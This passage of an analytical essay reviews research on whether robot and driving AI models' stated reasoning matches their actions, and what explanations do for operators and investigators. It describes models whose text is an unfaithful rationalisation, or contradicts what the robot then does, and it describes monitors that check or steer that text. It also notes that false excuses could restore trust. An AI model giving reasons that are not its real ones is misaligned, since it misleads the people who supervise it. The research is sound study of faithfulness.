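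The proof also assumes that when one step produces another, the two are consistent. A car that turned left whenever it wrote "turn right" would depend completely on its text and satisfy the formula, but it would fail the consistency test.

### Better driving without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues looked for such a gap in Alpamayo, Nvidia's driving model. They compared a version trained only to imitate annotated demonstrations with one also trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene in 200 samples, and the researchers measured which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

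Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the later version also reasoned better. But it also improved where both versions' texts fitted the scene equally badly, and where the earlier version's text was better. When the two versions wrote similar things, accuracy along the direction of travel improved about as much whether or not the text fitted the scene. In these cases, better reasons can't explain the improvement. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the 200 samples are split across six categories and nobody changed the text to see whether the driving changed. Foutter and colleagues also call the link inconclusive.

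They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge the five pairs, using 40,000 examples labelled by Gemini, many with deliberately planted contradictions. They rewarded a driving model for accurate paths and for traces that the critic found consistent. Gemini then judged traces from about 20,000 German scenes. Before any reinforcement learning, it rated 27.7% fully consistent. Rewarding only accurate paths raised this to 43.4%, and also rewarding consistency raised it to 61.4%. The model trained with the critic strayed slightly further from the human driver's path, by 4.32 metres on average instead of 4.17.

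Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini accepts. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair.

The hardest test used 66 German scenes to which Gemini had added a hazard, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. A model succeeded only if its text and its path both responded sensibly to the hazard and matched each other. The critic's model succeeded in 7.6% of scenes (about five) and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6% (about three). Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes.

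When paths and text were scored separately, the critic's model planned a proper response to 21 hazards, but its text identified a hazard and stated a fitting response in only 12 scenes. In at least nine scenes, the model planned a sensible reaction without properly accounting for the hazard in its text, so the reaction probably came from the image. Conversely, in one scene, the model rewarded only for its paths mentioned a newly added person in a high-visibility vest beside a delivery truck but did not slow down.

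### Rewriting the text

Changing the text while keeping everything else the same gives better evidence, and several groups did this in 2026. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often driving models did what they had written. ORION, which answers three rounds of questions about the scene before it plans a path, did best, with actions that matched its text 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation.

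A text that ORION had written before braking was then inserted throughout a drive on an empty road. At 81.9% of steps, the car planned to cover less ground over the next three seconds, and the average reduction was 0.44 metres. The same words in random order had practically the same effect (81.4% and 0.43 metres). Repeating the word "depicts" instead nearly doubled the average reduction. ORION's text evidently influences its driving, but the meaning doesn't seem to matter.

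Alpamayo 1.5's actions matched its text less often but changed in response to the text's meaning. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted reasoning about a car that wasn't there, the model slowed down and after 5.9 seconds was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. The effects were three to five times weaker in the version without the final reinforcement learning stage, which was partly meant to align text and action.

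Other groups found much smaller effects. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), texts that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration gave nearly identical paths as long as the model had either its camera images or a record of its recent motion. Alpamayo 1.5 showed no measurable effect. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested four models, including ORION and both versions of Alpamayo. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase so that a reaction to new wording wouldn't count as a reaction to meaning. The remaining effect was small compared with that of blanking the cameras.

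The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Nguyen and colleagues tested Alpamayo in a simulator that looks unlike the real roads it trained on. They warn that this probably weakened Alpamayo's vision and made the text look more influential than it normally is.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, also found that stated reasoning had some influence on driving in Alpamayo 1.5. They used another model to monitor the text as Alpamayo generated it and steer it towards correct statements. The share of correct traces rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions in 300 difficult clips fell from 46 to 32. Statements about braking more than doubled, to 6,066, and the total reduction in speed after them rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. But if that total is a simple sum, speed fell by an average of less than 0.01 metres per second after each statement.

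The same method did not improve task success on DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. The share of correct statements about what the gripper was holding rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success stayed at about 78%. In a separate test of 100 episodes per condition, the arm succeeded in 86% with its own text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text, differences too small to mean much. The same model's text matters far more when words alone determine the goal. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success lost to a wrong instruction by inserting a correct trace.

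These results suggest that the text influences the robot's choice most when the camera image doesn't determine it. When a worker is standing in plain view, the image alone may determine the choice, and the sentence on the screen could be false without affecting what the robot does.

### What an operator could notice

An operator can notice when a robot departs from its stated plan. If the soup is shown on the screen as the target but the gripper is holding the cream cheese, she can see that something is wrong without training in machine learning. But she may see it too late, because the movement has already begun. Small departures are also easy to miss, such as when a robot announces that it will slow down but barely does.

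An operator can't notice a rationalisation by watching a single action, because the text and the action agree. With a model like ORION, she would see the car's actions match its text nearly every time and would come to trust its reasons. Yet in Nguyen and colleagues' pedestrian scenes, between 60% and 72% of the time, ORION's text included things that weren't there. An attentive operator could catch an invented car by looking at the road, but she couldn't catch a true statement that played no part in the decision. An engineer could detect that by changing the text or the scene and running the model again.

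It is tempting to reply that none of this matters to someone who only wants to keep out of the robot's way. She needs an accurate prediction, and a text can predict an action without causing it, because the model computes both from the same image. This is a good argument as far as it goes. ORION's text would have been a fairly reliable warning in the situations tested, and a better one than Alpamayo's, although Alpamayo's has more influence on the driving. (Some of Alpamayo's mismatches were harmless, because its text went on calling for braking after the car had already slowed to a crawl.)

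But a manufacturer has to show that the text predicts its own robot's actions well, and for some robots it doesn't. Karnik and colleagues checked what DeepThinkVLA's gripper did after the robot announced a grasp or a release in its text. The gripper moved as announced in 9.0% of cases and the opposite way in 14.9%. In the rest it hardly moved, which may often have been reasonable because the arm was still on its way to the object. The opposite movements are harder to excuse. When the robot announced a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

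If a robot's stated reasons match its actions in ordinary conditions, that is also weak evidence that they will match in unusual ones, where people most need a warning. In one of Foutter and colleagues' altered scenes, Alpamayo generated text saying it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

People also use a robot's stated reasons to predict what it will do next time. After an accurate warning of "Stopping: worker close ahead", a worker may step in front of the toy robot tomorrow without his vest, expecting it to stop. A manufacturer that has tested only how well the text predicts the next action would do better to display "Stopping" and leave out the reason until it has tested the reason too. But "Stopping" alone won't be enough where 1.1.6(g) requires a "why".

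## What explanations do for the people who receive them

A duty to explain is worthwhile only if the explanation helps the person who receives it. Experiments give fairly good evidence that explanations can help people predict what a robot will do next. Explanations can also raise people's trust in a robot, but this is a benefit only if the robot deserves that trust, and most of the experiments didn't check whether it did. There is much less evidence that explanations help anyone step in in time, repair a fault or contest an accident.

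### Predicting the next action

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, measured predictions and trust with the same robot. They trained a Baxter robot to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps. People demonstrated the task 64 times wearing a glove that measured force, because a camera can't record how hard someone pushes on a cap. The robot combined two pieces of software. The planner learned which sequences of actions open a bottle, and the haptic model learned to choose the next action from the forces on the gripper.

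The researchers then divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched one video in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. Four groups also got an explanation, either a live display of the planner's steps, a live display of the forces, both displays, or a written summary at the end. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. They then watched a new attempt without explanation and repeatedly predicted the next action from a list of eight.

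| Explanation | Average trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Planner's steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Steps and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

Random guesses would have been right 12.5% of the time. Compared with no explanation, the two displays together improved predictions by 16 percentage points (about 0.85 standard deviations), a large effect after only two videos. Some of this improvement may come from learning the action names, which appeared in both the planner's display and the answer options. Showing the forces alone made no reliable difference to predictions or trust.

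The robot relied heavily on those forces. On the bottle with the most difficult cap, the haptic model alone did better than the planner alone. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the components that produce the most trust aren't necessarily the ones that contribute most to performance. This is true of the most difficult bottle, but across all five bottles each component alone did about equally well. A regulator should worry more that people trusted the robot just as much when the display left out the forces, because a manufacturer could then hide much of what determines the robot's movements without losing any trust.

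People who read the written summary predicted the robot's actions better than those who got no explanation, but they didn't trust it more. Edmonds and colleagues therefore consider the summary an ineffective way to gain trust. But this may be the best result in the table for an operator who has to keep out of the robot's way, because she learns what the robot tends to do without trusting it more.

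Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried to teach people a whole policy in advance. The robots were simulated on small grids. One was a taxi that delivered a package and lost points for every move and for driving through mud. After watching demonstrations, 39 online participants practised predicting the robot's route on new grids. A control group only drew the route, and a second group also explained their reasoning. A third group saw a flawed route, chosen to match a common mistake by earlier learners, and had to say what was wrong before correcting it. Maths teachers have had some success with this last method.

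The method didn't clearly work for robots. The data supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The abstract reports that the flawed examples and written reasoning improved retention, but only 30 people took the second test a day later, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct routes and 0.23 for the cost of the errors). With about a dozen people per group, the study could have missed a real benefit.

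### When to explain and what to say

An operator would soon stop reading the explanations of a robot that explained everything. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) gave 33 people from universities written scenarios about a household robot in a kitchen. In one, the user asks the robot to load the cups from the table into the dishwasher, but the robot goes to the dishwasher first, leaving the cups there on the table. Participants rated their surprise on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted an explanation.

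Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If the formula used the raw surprise ratings, about 42% of people who weren't surprised at all would want an explanation, rising to 89% at the middle of the scale. A robot that explained only surprising actions would therefore leave many people without an explanation they wanted.

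Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. Naming only the action scored 1.53, and naming only the overall goal scored 1.59. The highest-rated kind, at 4.38, gave the fact that made the difference, such as that the robot can't open the dishwasher while its hands are full. Adding an unnecessary further action lowered the score to 4.06, and a long list of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88. For the toy robot, the fact that made the difference was the vest, so people would probably prefer "worker in a vest close ahead" to "worker close ahead".

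Wang and colleagues turned these answers into a procedure. The robot keeps a list of which actions a user expects to follow each other. When its next action isn't on the list, it explains the action and adds it, so it explains the same surprise only once. Each user can have a separate list, which would help a new employee who hasn't seen the earlier explanations. But the procedure takes its reasons from conditions that a programmer wrote into the robot's plans, so it wouldn't work for a learned policy. The participants also judged explanations on paper and never had to use one.

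### Trust that the robot may not deserve

In the experiment by Edmonds and colleagues, every group judged the same robot after one success and one failure, yet the groups' average trust ranged from 70 to 83. These ratings don't show which group judged the robot most accurately. To show that explanations produce the right amount of trust, an experiment would have to compare a reliable robot with an unreliable one and find that explanations raised trust in the first and lowered it in the second.

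In Webb, Huang and colleagues' *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate for about 20 minutes. Halfway through, the robot refused to come and help. Half of the players got the message "I'm busy", and the others read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. The robot came back after 30 seconds in both cases.

The players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game. The refusal lowered trust about equally with a reason (from 7.95 to 4.74) and without one (from 8.11 to 4.26). By the end, trust had recovered to 7.89 with the reason but only to 6.21 without it. A longer questionnaire before and after the game gives less support for explanations, because scores fell by almost the same amount in both groups (5.8 and 6.4 points). "I'm busy" is also rather curt, so some of the difference may come from politeness.

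The robot was helping someone, but the players couldn't see this, so a false excuse would presumably have restored their trust just as well. Manufacturers who want customers to forgive their robots can use this result whether or not the robots' reasons are true.

A robot can also recover trust by working properly. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), online participants watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. After a failure, successful attempts restored the robot's perceived reliability without any explanation or apology. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), which used construction-style tasks, found that success and failure had the strongest effects on trust. The robot's expressions after an error restored some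 trust, but pessimistic participants cared more about seeing the robot correct itself. Trust based on performance can still be mistaken, but it at least depends on what the robot does.

Too much trust becomes dangerous when it changes what people do, so *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats over-reliance as behaviour rather than a feeling. In the toy warehouse, over-reliance would mean letting the robot drive on when someone should stop it.

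Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, measured such behaviour in participants who supervised a robot while doing a task of their own. In the first trials, those who had received an explanation of how the robot would behave were more likely to concentrate on their own task, at the risk of neglecting the robot. The difference shrank over further trials and didn't appear in the participants' survey answers.

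Rosenthal and Carter see this as a way to counteract the novelty of an unfamiliar robot. That is reasonable if the robot is reliable, because watching it constantly wastes the supervisor's time. But the explanation led people to supervise the robot less when they had the least experience of it, so they would have been less likely to notice a fault like the toy rule's.

More transparency doesn't necessarily make people more careful either. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency, participants tended to believe it and assume the person had forgotten or overlooked something. Outside robotics, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people over-relied on AI assistants most when their trust was 9 or 10 out of 10. None of these experiments directly shows an explanation persuading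 people to accept a robot's mistake, but they suggest that this could happen and that a satisfaction survey wouldn't detect it.

### Seconds to react

An operator who sees the toy robot approaching a man without a vest has a few seconds to press the stop button. The message "Driving on" would help her if it appeared early enough. A message giving the robot's reason would take longer to read and might reassure her when she should be acting.

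The best-documented experiments can't show how she would react. Participants watched videos in Edmonds and colleagues' study, placed bets in Violette and colleagues' study, and played a game with a robot they could call but not stop in Webb and colleagues' study. Nobody was in danger. Webb and colleagues understandably chose a game because people in real danger are hard to study, but players who risk only their score may read a message more calmly than people who risk an injury.

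The studies were also short. Narayan's second test came within 36 hours of the first, whereas an operator may work beside the same robot for years. The effect in Rosenthal and Carter's study weakened within a single experiment, so other effects might disappear by the end of the first week. They might also grow as people get used to accepting the robot's reasons without checking them. A robot maker could find out by recording, over several months with the reasons switched on or off, how often operators intervene and how often they should have.

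Some ways to protect an operator don't require her to read anything. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* suggests that after repeated errors, a robot should automatically ask a person for confirmation or switch to a safer fallback. Even two errors made people less willing to give the robot further work.

### Repairing a failure

Once the robot has stopped, the operator has minutes rather than seconds, and she can use a correct explanation to work out what to fix. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could produce such an explanation. They put a TIAGo robot in a studio apartment and staged 20 situations, mostly failures, such as a blocked route or a person who refused to help. Three versions of each task and three ways of asking about it gave 180 questions.

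In one version of the software, a single language model read all of the robot's logs. It identified the real cause in 73% of cases and included something false in 28%. In another version, each part of the robot had its own explainer, and a selector chose which one should answer. This version identified the real cause in 97% of cases and included something false in 7%. When every explainer answered and a language model merged the results, the merged answer included the real cause in 92% of cases and something false in 32%.

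The mixture of true and false reasons is a problem for someone trying to repair the robot. In one case, the robot couldn't fetch a coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disables navigation. The merged answer included this reason, but also a false one, that the robot had planned its route wrongly. An operator who believed both might unplug the robot and then waste half an hour looking for a fault in the plan.

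The version with the selector was also faster, taking 1.7 seconds on average, compared with 7.9 for the single model and 10.1 for the merged version. All three are fast enough for a repair, but if the toy robot's closeness to a worker rises by 0.1 every second, it goes from 0.1 to about 0.9 in the time the single model takes to answer.

These results come from a robot made of separate programs that log what they do, so they provide little evidence about explaining a VLA, although they could apply to the conventional software around one. Three of the researchers graded the answers without knowing which version had produced them. Love and colleagues didn't test whether better explanations helped anyone repair the robot faster.

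### Months to investigate

An investigator has far more time than an operator and far less reason to trust the robot's own explanations. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data. They call it "ethical" because they think it would be unethical not to have one.

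Suppose the toy robot hits a worker and then displays "I did not detect anyone." A draft standard for the recorder, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), has separate fields for the movement the control system demanded and the movement the motor made. If the control system demanded a stop and the wheels kept turning, the fault is in the brakes or the motor, and the robot's explanation is irrelevant. If the control system never demanded a stop, the camera images can show whether the worker was in view. The recorder can also store the robot's text replies, so the investigator can compare what the robot told people with what happened.

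*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through an invented case. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and her robot fails to call for help. Rose can't remember where the robot was, her neighbour didn't notice it, and a paramedic saw it wandering aimlessly. The recorder shows that the robot had kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, that its navigation sensors were producing bad data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection.

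The investigators then ask of each possible cause whether the outcome would have been the same without it. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but wearing it wouldn't have helped, because the bracelet also sent its signal through the hub. The disinfectant that a cleaner wiped over the robot every week had probably damaged the sensors. The robot could truthfully have said "I lost my connection", but it couldn't have mentioned the disinfectant. The recorder couldn't have captured it either, and the investigators learned about it by interviewing the cleaner.

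The draft standard leaves much of what a robot records up to the manufacturer. Records of the robot's operation must include the time and a checksum, but the fields for sensors, movements and decisions are all optional, presumably because robots differ so much. The field for a decision and its reason holds a short code followed by text. The maker of a VLA could fill it with the reasoning trace, but the trace may be a rationalisation, and storing it securely doesn't make it true.

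There is also no dedicated field for the policy's parameters, which an investigator would need in order to recompute the robot's decision. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that a recorder would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot decided wrongly. But this claim is about robots with a separate component for ethical reasoning, whose internal states the recorder would store, and a VLA has no such component.

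An investigator would also have to get to the recorder quickly, because it overwrites its oldest records when its memory is full. Flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and some car recorders keep only 30 seconds, so a robot that returns to work after a minor collision could erase the evidence. The Machinery Regulation's one-year duty would require records of safety decisions to be kept for longer.

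Developers have built and tested recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). An invented accident can't show that investigators reach better conclusions with a recorder than without one. Winfield and colleagues planned a fairer test using three staged accidents, with volunteers playing the victims, witnesses and investigators.

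Even a good recorder might not help the injured worker contest the company's account. Winfield and colleagues model robot investigations on aviation, where investigators try to prevent future accidents and nobody may use the information they collect to pursue a legal claim. That rule encourages witnesses to speak openly. If robot investigations followed it, the worker would need a separate right to see the recording.

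## Whether requiring explanations costs performance

A robot maker could accept that explanations help some people and still oppose a duty to provide them, because the duty might make robots worse at their work. The argument goes as follows:

1. On some robot tasks, the best policy is one that no person can follow.
2. A duty to explain requires a policy that a person can follow.
3. On those tasks, a company that complies must therefore use a weaker policy.
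4. In hazardous work, a weaker policy means more harm.

A law meant to protect people who work near robots would then injure some of them. The evidence supports the first premise for at least some robots that work from camera images. But the second premise is false for most existing duties, and a policy with a lower score isn't always more dangerous.

### Readable policies and their scores

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the best-known case against the first premise, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people too readily assume that an accurate model has to be opaque. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as accurately as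 COMPAS does. Rudin expects to find other such cases because, for many problems, a large number of different models fit the data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be readable.

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables in which every column already means something to a person, such as "previous offences". The toy rule is readable for the same reason, because its inputs are closeness, speed and a vest. A VLA gets pixels, and no short list of rules about individual pixels could find a worker in an aisle. Rudin also describes a network that identifies a bird by matching parts of the photograph to parts of its training photographs, and shows the matches. That makes recognition easier to follow, but a robot also has to turn what it recognises into movement many times a minute.

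Control tasks with meaningful inputs are a closer test. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A recording of the network at work doesn't provide enough training data, because the tree will make mistakes that lead to situations the network never got into. VIPER therefore lets the tree take control, looks up what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches, adds those answers to the data and fits a new tree. It repeats this several times, giving more weight to situations in which a wrong action would do more harm.

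In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) used this method and simpler variants to make about 40,000 small policies from trained networks. The policies were trees, weighted sums like the toy rule, or very small networks. They almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. On simulated walking robots and Atari games, they didn't match them on average, although some fairly readable policies solved Pong and a running task for a simulated robot with 17 inputs. None solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs, even though software had already converted the game's picture into a list of objects. That made the policies' job easier than that of a robot that works from a camera.

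Trees can also be trained on the task itself instead of copied from a network, as Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) did in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. The table gives average scores over 25 runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Neural network | Tree trained directly | Best tree copied from a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 476 |
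| Driving a weak car up a hill | 95 | 94 | 97 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | -191 | -323 | -854 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | -57 | -150 |
| Crossing a grid with lava | 0.760 | 0.953 | 0.799 |

Kohler and colleagues count the landing task as solved at a score of 200, and no tree comes close to that. They count the pendulum task as solved at -400, which the directly trained tree meets, although the network scores higher. A tree compares one input at a time with a threshold. This suits a grid of squares, where the tree beat the network, much better than it suits a landing, where the right thrust depends on height, speed and angle together.

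For a robot that works from camera images, the readable alternative is usually a program. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that seven experienced robot programmers wrote scripts for seven simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube and wiping up a spill, and debugged them until they succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. The scripts call large vision models to find objects, and nobody can read those models either. A person can therefore check what the robot does after it locates the cube, but not why it mistook another object for the cube.

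Fu and colleagues also tested a system that writes and revises such programs by itself, using versions of the LIBERO tasks in which memorised movements tend to fail. When objects swapped places, the programs succeeded in about 20% of attempts and π0.5 in 25%. When the instruction named a different object, the programs succeeded in 16% and π0.5 in under 1%. However, *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) reports success rates of 34% and 27% for π0.5 on the same groups of tasks, both higher than the programs' rates. The result evidently depends a lot on how researchers train and test the VLA.

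The most recent comparison, *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), gave two general-purpose AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a set of ready-made robot motions, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. In one condition, the model wrote a complete program in advance. In the other, it looked at the scene after every motion and chose the next one.

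| Controller | Five tasks | Folding clothes | Stacking blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program written in advance by Astra | 24% | 0% | 40% |
| Program written in advance by Opus | 24% | 0% | 60% |
| Astra choosing each motion | 52% | 0% | 60% |
| Opus choosing each motion | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| π0.5 | 18.7% | 38.7% | 13.3% |
| Best learned policy on the public leaderboard | 58.1% | 80.0% | 69.3% |

The first four rows rest on only 25 attempts each, and the leaderboard uses a different procedure, so small differences are not meaningful. But the programs did far worse than the best learned policy, especially at folding clothes. The ready-made motions probably did not cause most of the gap, because a person using them succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts. The programs had to specify in advance what the robot would do next, and nobody can list every shape a dropped shirt may take.

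Letting a model choose each motion closes most of the gap, but the robot's decisions then depend on an unreadable model again. Someone reading the log could see which motion ran and check its code, but couldn't see why the model chose it. The first premise therefore looks true for now on tasks like folding clothes.

### Which duties need a readable policy

Almost no duty in European law requires anyone to understand how a robot's policy works from beginning to end. A manufacturer can announce a robot's planned actions by adding a component that predicts them accurately, without changing the policy. Recording a decision takes storage, and a stop button works on any robot. Even the GDPR may require only a counterfactual explanation, which an engineer can find by rerunning the unchanged policy.

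The second premise becomes more plausible if a regulator requires the reason a robot displays to be the real reason for its decision. Nobody can yet guarantee that for a VLA, so the requirement could push a manufacturer towards a simpler policy, at least for the decisions the robot has to explain.

Proving how a robot will behave takes only a line of arithmetic for the toy rule. For a neural network, the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, according to work that Kohler and colleagues cite, which makes such proofs infeasible for anything the size of a VLA. A regulator who required one for every movement would in effect ban VLAs.

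Rudin herself proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. By definition this rule sacrifices no performance, although a company has to pay to search for a readable model. Her weaker version only requires companies to report how well readable models did. For the spacecraft, that report would list scores of 241 and -57, and anyone could see why the company chose the network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) measures the loss of performance in more detail, by removing branches from a copied tree step by step and recording the score after each cut.

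A duty to explain can also be limited to the conventional safety software around a VLA. The VLA then works as well as before, and the robot loses performance only when that software stops it unnecessarily.

### What it costs to produce reasons

In several experiments, robots performed better when they gave reasons in words. The third premise predicts the opposite, that they would perform worse if a regulator required such reasons. Wu, Li and colleagues' robot, for example, did much better on new combinations of tasks when it wrote plans. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) tried to find out where such gains come from.

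Researchers trained three versions of the same model. The first saw no written reasons. The second learned to write reasons and used them to generate each movement. The third learned to write the same reasons, but the researchers did not let the part that generates movements read them. On some tasks, the third version doesn't need to write anything when it is in use.

| Measure | No reasons | Reasons written and used | Reasons in training only |
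|---|---|---|---|
| Success on standard LIBERO tasks | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Success on disturbed LIBERO tasks | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Time per LIBERO decision | 147 ms | 495 ms | 147 ms |
| Score in simulated driving | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Time per driving decision | 127 ms | 269 ms | 127 ms |

Robots that had learned to write reasons performed clearly better when conditions changed. Writing the reasons before each movement added very little to this improvement and caused a delay. The delay matters because the LIBERO arm needs new movements every 250 milliseconds, and the version that writes first takes nearly twice that long.

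A company that wanted the best robot would therefore train it on reasons and then switch the text off. If the law required text, the robot could write it while already moving. Lu and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test it as a source of explanations. It would hardly reduce performance, but the text would be a rationalisation, because in this model it can't influence the movement it accompanies.

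The text does improve performance when it serves as a memory. In one task, the robot has to press a button a certain number of times, and the camera can't show how often it has already done so. Without notes, the model succeeded in 7.7% of attempts. With its own earlier notes, it succeeded in 73.3% when it wrote each note before moving and 74.3% when it wrote the note during the movement. An operator who reads these notes is therefore reading something the robot's next action depends on.

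Other researchers have tried to keep the text but generate it faster. In embodied chain-of-thought, a common design, the robot writes out the task, a plan, the current step, the next movement and the objects it can see before every action. One model took about five seconds to do this each time. Suppose the toy robot is that slow and sees a worker in a vest at a closeness of 0.4 while driving at 0.5. The score is 0.55, so it drives on. If closeness rises by 0.1 every second, it reaches 0.9 by the time the robot looks again. The score is now 0.80, so the robot should stop, but the order to stop arrives five seconds later, after the robot has hit the worker.

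Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, noticed that most of this text hardly changes from one moment to the next. On average, only 8.4% of the plan was new. Their software therefore reuses the previous text as a starting point and writes all the parts in parallel rather than one after another. In a second, asynchronous variant, the robot acts on whatever text is available while the software updates the rest in the background.

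| Version | Time per action, simulation | Success, simulation | Time per action, real arm | Success, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,997 ms | 70.3% | 5,556 ms | 64.0% |
| Fast ECoT | 2,156 ms | 80.0% | 2,479 ms | 63.3% |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 686 ms | 77.5% | 716 ms | 70.0% |

At 686 milliseconds per action, the toy robot would have stopped at a closeness of about 0.54. So most of the cost in time is avoidable. (Some of it is avoidable without any reuse of text, because simply storing the original model's parameters less precisely cut the simulated time to 2,180 milliseconds and raised success to 75.3%.)

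Duan and colleagues also tested whether the robot's actions depend on its text. They cut the text off after each part, forced the robot to choose an action, and measured how far that action was from the one it chose after the full text. A large difference suggests that the robot relies on the missing text. By this measure, Fast ECoT was about as faithful as the original for most parts of the text, but the asynchronous variant was generally less faithful, probably because its text lags behind its actions. The asynchronous variant was also the fastest and did best on the real arm, so a company that compared only speed and success would choose it and give its customers less faithful explanations.

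The test is fairly crude. It shows that the action changes when text is missing, but this could also happen if the robot reacted to the amount of text rather than its meaning, as the driving model ORION seemed to do.

Several models from 2026 do without readable text. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (Bai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with short lists of numbers that the model passes to itself, because sentences are slow to generate and fit poorly with continuous movement. Wu, Matsushima and Ota make a similar argument. A sentence such as "First stack the bowls" covers many seconds of movement and hardly determines what the arm should do in the next half second.

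The model produces at most two internal "thoughts" per decision, each compressed to 128 numbers. During training, a second copy of the model has to predict the right movements from the same numbers, so they can't be a code that only one copy can use. The model averaged 64.0% success on the modified LIBERO tasks, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. The gains were larger where objects had moved (26.8% to 39.3%) or the task had changed (24.8% to 37.1%). On two real robots, average success on the steps of a task improved by 40.4% and 26.3%.

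Wu, Matsushima and Ota call this reasoning "shareable" and "verifiable", by which they mean that another copy of the model can use it, although a person can't read it. They plotted the numbers while a robot sorted clothes, and when someone threw the green socks from the left side to the right, the values moved towards the pattern for socks on the right. An engineer could learn something from such plots, but an operator couldn't read them during a shift.

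These models are the best evidence for the third premise, because forcing one of them to reason in words might make it slower or clumsier. But the main comparisons don't include a model built to write out its reasons, so it is unknown how much performance a company would lose by going back to text. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the company might lose very little if it trained the model on the text but let the robot move without waiting for the text.

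### Whether a lower score means more harm

The fourth premise is sometimes obviously right. If a readable program dropped one patient in ten and an opaque policy dropped one in a thousand under the same conditions, a hospital should use the opaque policy. That conclusion assumes that the score measures harm and that the test resembles the job.

Performance scores often measure something other than harm. Suppose the warehouse replaces the toy rule with one that ignores vests and, at a speed of 0.5, stops for anybody at a closeness of 0.46. The robot would stop earlier for people without vests, so it would make fewer deliveries per hour and score worse, but it would injure fewer people. In Lu and colleagues' driving test, the two versions trained on reasons had almost the same overall score. The version that wrote its reasons first caused collisions in 5.5% of drives, and the other did in 6.7%,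 but the order reverses when all collisions are counted regardless of fault (16.9% and 15.6%). Someone has to decide which of these numbers measures harm before calling a lower-scoring policy more dangerous.

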